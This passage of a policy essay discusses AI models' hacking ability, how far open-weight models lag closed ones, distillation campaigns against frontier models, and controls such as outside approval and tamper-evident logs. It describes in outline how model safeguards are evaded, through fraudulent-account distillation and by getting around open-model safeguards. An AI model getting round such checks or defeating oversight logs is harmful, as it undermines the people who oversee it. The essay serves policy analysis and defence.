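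Written standards are still necessary at the highest levels, where no test can be realistic enough. SL5 is meant to stop a leading state that spends years on the theft. If a few testers fail to get in after several weeks, the company can probably resist attackers like them. To judge whether it could resist a state, an inspector also has to examine how the company built its network, who supplied the equipment and whether anyone can work on it alone.

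## What access restrictions cannot reach

Even a company that passes every inspection controls only its own models. A competitor can publish a similar model for anyone to download, or train one on the answers that the restricted model gives to customers. Inside the company, the rules constrain engineers more than they constrain the leaders who can change them. Restrictions also keep out many people who would have used the model well.

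### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once somebody publishes an open-weight model that is as good at hacking as a closed one, attackers no longer need to steal the closed model or get past its classifiers. Restricting the closed model therefore only delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind.

The latest estimate, published by the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models* on 16 October 2026, puts open models six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The best open model on Epoch's hacking index at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures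 don't show that the gap has widened since July.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. The simulated network had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder for both open and closed models.

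Open models trail closed ones by less in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a closed model released only 64 days earlier, by the researcher Sebastian Raschka's count, as summarized in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. But the measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

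The typical gap of six to seven months may not apply to an unusually capable model. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. When US and British testers ran Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on the network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5, according to NIST. If the typical gap does apply to Mythos Preview, its first users' head start, which began in April, ended in October or November.

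### What a head start is worth

Early access can greatly help a defender. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Six months at April's pace would equal about seven years at the old one, though the pace would presumably drop as the easier flaws ran out. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the developers' own better techniques for using them.

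A fix protects people only once they install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla therefore usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, but attackers can still compare the old code with the new. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could, on its own, build eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch AI then ran a similar test with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. For six Firefox releases, the model turned fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.

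In an invented example, a restricted model finds a software flaw on 1 January, the developers publish a fix on 1 March, and an open model that can find the flaw by itself appears on 1 July. The table shows how long attackers could exploit the flaw against each user before that user installs the fix.

| User | Attackers have the restricted model from January | Attackers must find the flaw themselves in July | Attackers exploit the published fix from March |
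|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates within two weeks | 2.5 months | Never | 0.5 months |
| Office that updates after three months | 5 months | Never | 3 months |
| Hospital that updates after a year | 14 months | 8 months | 12 months |

If attackers can exploit published fixes at once, the restriction spares every user two months of danger, the time the developers took to write the fix. The rest of the danger comes from slow updates. The hospital would gain far more by installing the fix within a month than by persuading Anthropic to restrict Mythos for longer. The six months still help developers, who can repair many flaws before attackers can find them.

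### Can a government stop publication?

A government that wants to restrict open weights has to act before anyone publishes them. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

US controls have mostly not covered open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. The June 2026 order relies on the theory that answering a prompt can be an export, but that theory would not cover downloaded models, because their users don't need the developer to answer their prompts. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the United States and would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are.

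The strongest open models come from China, where US law has less reach. US proposals have included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that barring US businesses from using these models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Stopping American developers from publishing open models could also backfire. Governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere would then build on Chinese models, according to an article in Just Security.

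Chinese rules could do more. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Such a rule might apply to Moonshot and Z.ai before they publish their models, though officials would have to decide whether it covers a general model that happens to be good at hacking.

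### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor that can't get a model's weights can still learn from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build rival models this way.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the most detailed public case. In February the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and others had it grade answers, which is useful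 for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The NSA, CISA and FBI said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and another model. They also named five other Chinese companies.

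OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another campaign, which began in July 2026. It targeted the models' reasoning, which is normally hidden from users. OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Anthropic explained how it traced the accounts in its own case but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

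Limits on each account do little against copying on this scale. In Anthropic's case, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy programmer could reach that in a few weeks, so a cap low enough to stop the copying would also stop the programmer. Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work either, because the operators replace them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on the same prompt.

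Anthropic has since said that early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. But anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK said that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences were reportedly looser. If the sources are right, one company's limits partly move the copying to its least protected competitor, which is an argument for a common minimum standard.

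Developers have also bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The people selling these records may have used the model for ordinary work, so their account activity would not look suspicious. The AI company has to rely on its customers not to sell their conversations.

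Blocking dangerous answers is more useful than limiting accounts, because nobody can copy an answer the model never gave. If the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable models stop them from writing exploits, data harvested from the models should contain few exploits. This might help explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking, if Moonshot trained it on Fable's answers, as a US science adviser alleged. The Decoder notes that the test results fit the allegation, but Kimi K3 could have lagged for other reasons.

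Open models would keep improving even if distillation stopped completely. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judges that copying Claude was clearly part of how Moonshot built the model, but far from all of it. An unofficial early estimate put Kimi K3's general ability exactly on the trend for Chinese models.

### Rules that leaders can change

A two-person rule that stops an engineer does much less to stop a chief executive who can dismiss both approvers, or a board that can repeal the rule. A chief executive who wanted to use an unrestricted model to break into a rival's systems would not have to steal the weights, because the company already has them. Tighter restrictions on everyone else also increase the advantage of the few people who can exempt themselves.

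In the July 2026 letter on open weights, whose text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), technology companies warn that relying on a small number of closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers." Amodei worries more about governments. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A company's access policy would have no effect on such a model.

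Anthropic recommends that the industry eventually have controls strong enough to stop a chief executive. One such control would require an outside body to approve any change that loosens access, while letting the company tighten access immediately. To enforce this, the software would have to reject new settings that lack the outside body's cryptographic signature. Under OPAQUE's proposed standard for weights on customers' machines, both the model's builder and a custodian similarly sign the list of approved programs.

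Outside approval has weaknesses too. The company still runs the machines, so its leaders could order staff to build a second system that doesn't require approval. Inspections could make that harder to hide, and legal penalties could make staff more willing to refuse. The approver may also be slow in an emergency or depend on the company for money. If the approver is a government, its officials gain power over a company they may be in a dispute with, as the US government was with Anthropic before the June order.

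The company can also keep a log that its leaders can't secretly alter. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a short code, *hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*), where H is a function whose result changes if either input changes. Each code depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every later code. If the company sends the newest code to an outsider every hour, the outsider can later detect any change to the entries that code covers.

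Protecting the entries in a log does not reveal an action that nobody recorded. The system that releases a model's weights should therefore do so only after it has written an entry. Somebody outside the company also has to read the log and be free to report what it contains.

Another answer is to have more companies hold powerful models, so that no single leader has such an advantage. But each additional holder adds another place where weights can leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder had an independent 5% chance of a leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year would be 5% with one holder and about 23% with five.

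Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download it, but this spreads power less evenly than it seems to, because people with a lot of computing power can do far more with the model. Kimi K3's file is about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes at least eight high-end chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### The July letter and its critics

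The July letter came soon after Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley, while the US government was considering action against Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories in late July, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. By 3 August there were more than 270.

The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without paying the highest prices or depending on one supplier. They also think that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find problems in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one. AISI agrees in part, noting that users of open models can keep their data on their own machines, that no supplier can withdraw the model from them, and that some safety research requires the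 weights.

Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to analyze the July attack on its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. But attackers can use the same model, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers were already discussing on Russian-language forums how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

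Amodei accepts much of the letter and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. By contrast, developers can repair a software flaw in days and send the fix to millions of computers, which is a good reason to treat biological and software threats differently.

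Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Anthropic competes with those models. Microsoft and Nvidia also openly acknowledge the risks, writing in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards on open weights "are no longer universally enforceable", as described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

The letter's case against a general ban is persuasive, but its case against narrower rules is weaker. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Released weights cannot be recalled, so waiting for harm means acting too late to prevent it. Amodei would instead require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release. Tech Policy Press also calls bans a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.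 The tests would have to cover Chinese developers too, as Amodei acknowledges, and someone would have to decide what happens when a model fails.

### Publishing a model that knows less about hacking

Developers have tried to reduce the danger without keeping the weights closed, a middle course that Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for in *Beyond the Binary*. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That head start was much shorter than the six to seven months by which open models trail closed ones.

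Moonshot changed the model itself by removing cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still outperformed its predecessor.

Weakening a model's hacking skills has an advantage over adding a classifier, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the weakened model. The protection therefore doesn't depend on how careful those people are, though a determined group could train the skills back in with data, computing power and some expertise. Defenders also lose these skills.

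A drop from 90.5% to 81% means the model fails twice as often, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%. Suppose an attack requires five tasks in a row, and the model is as likely to succeed at each as it was on the test. With one try at each task, the chance of completing the attack falls from 61% to 35%. With two tries at each, it falls only from 96% to 83%. The measure should therefore help most when failed attempts alert a defender, and least when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

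Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model as good at hacking as Mythos might meet that aim, because Mythos has already moved the frontier. The limit would then loosen whenever another company built a model that was better at hacking, even if that company kept the model closed. A fixed maximum score on a test that outsiders run would avoid this problem.
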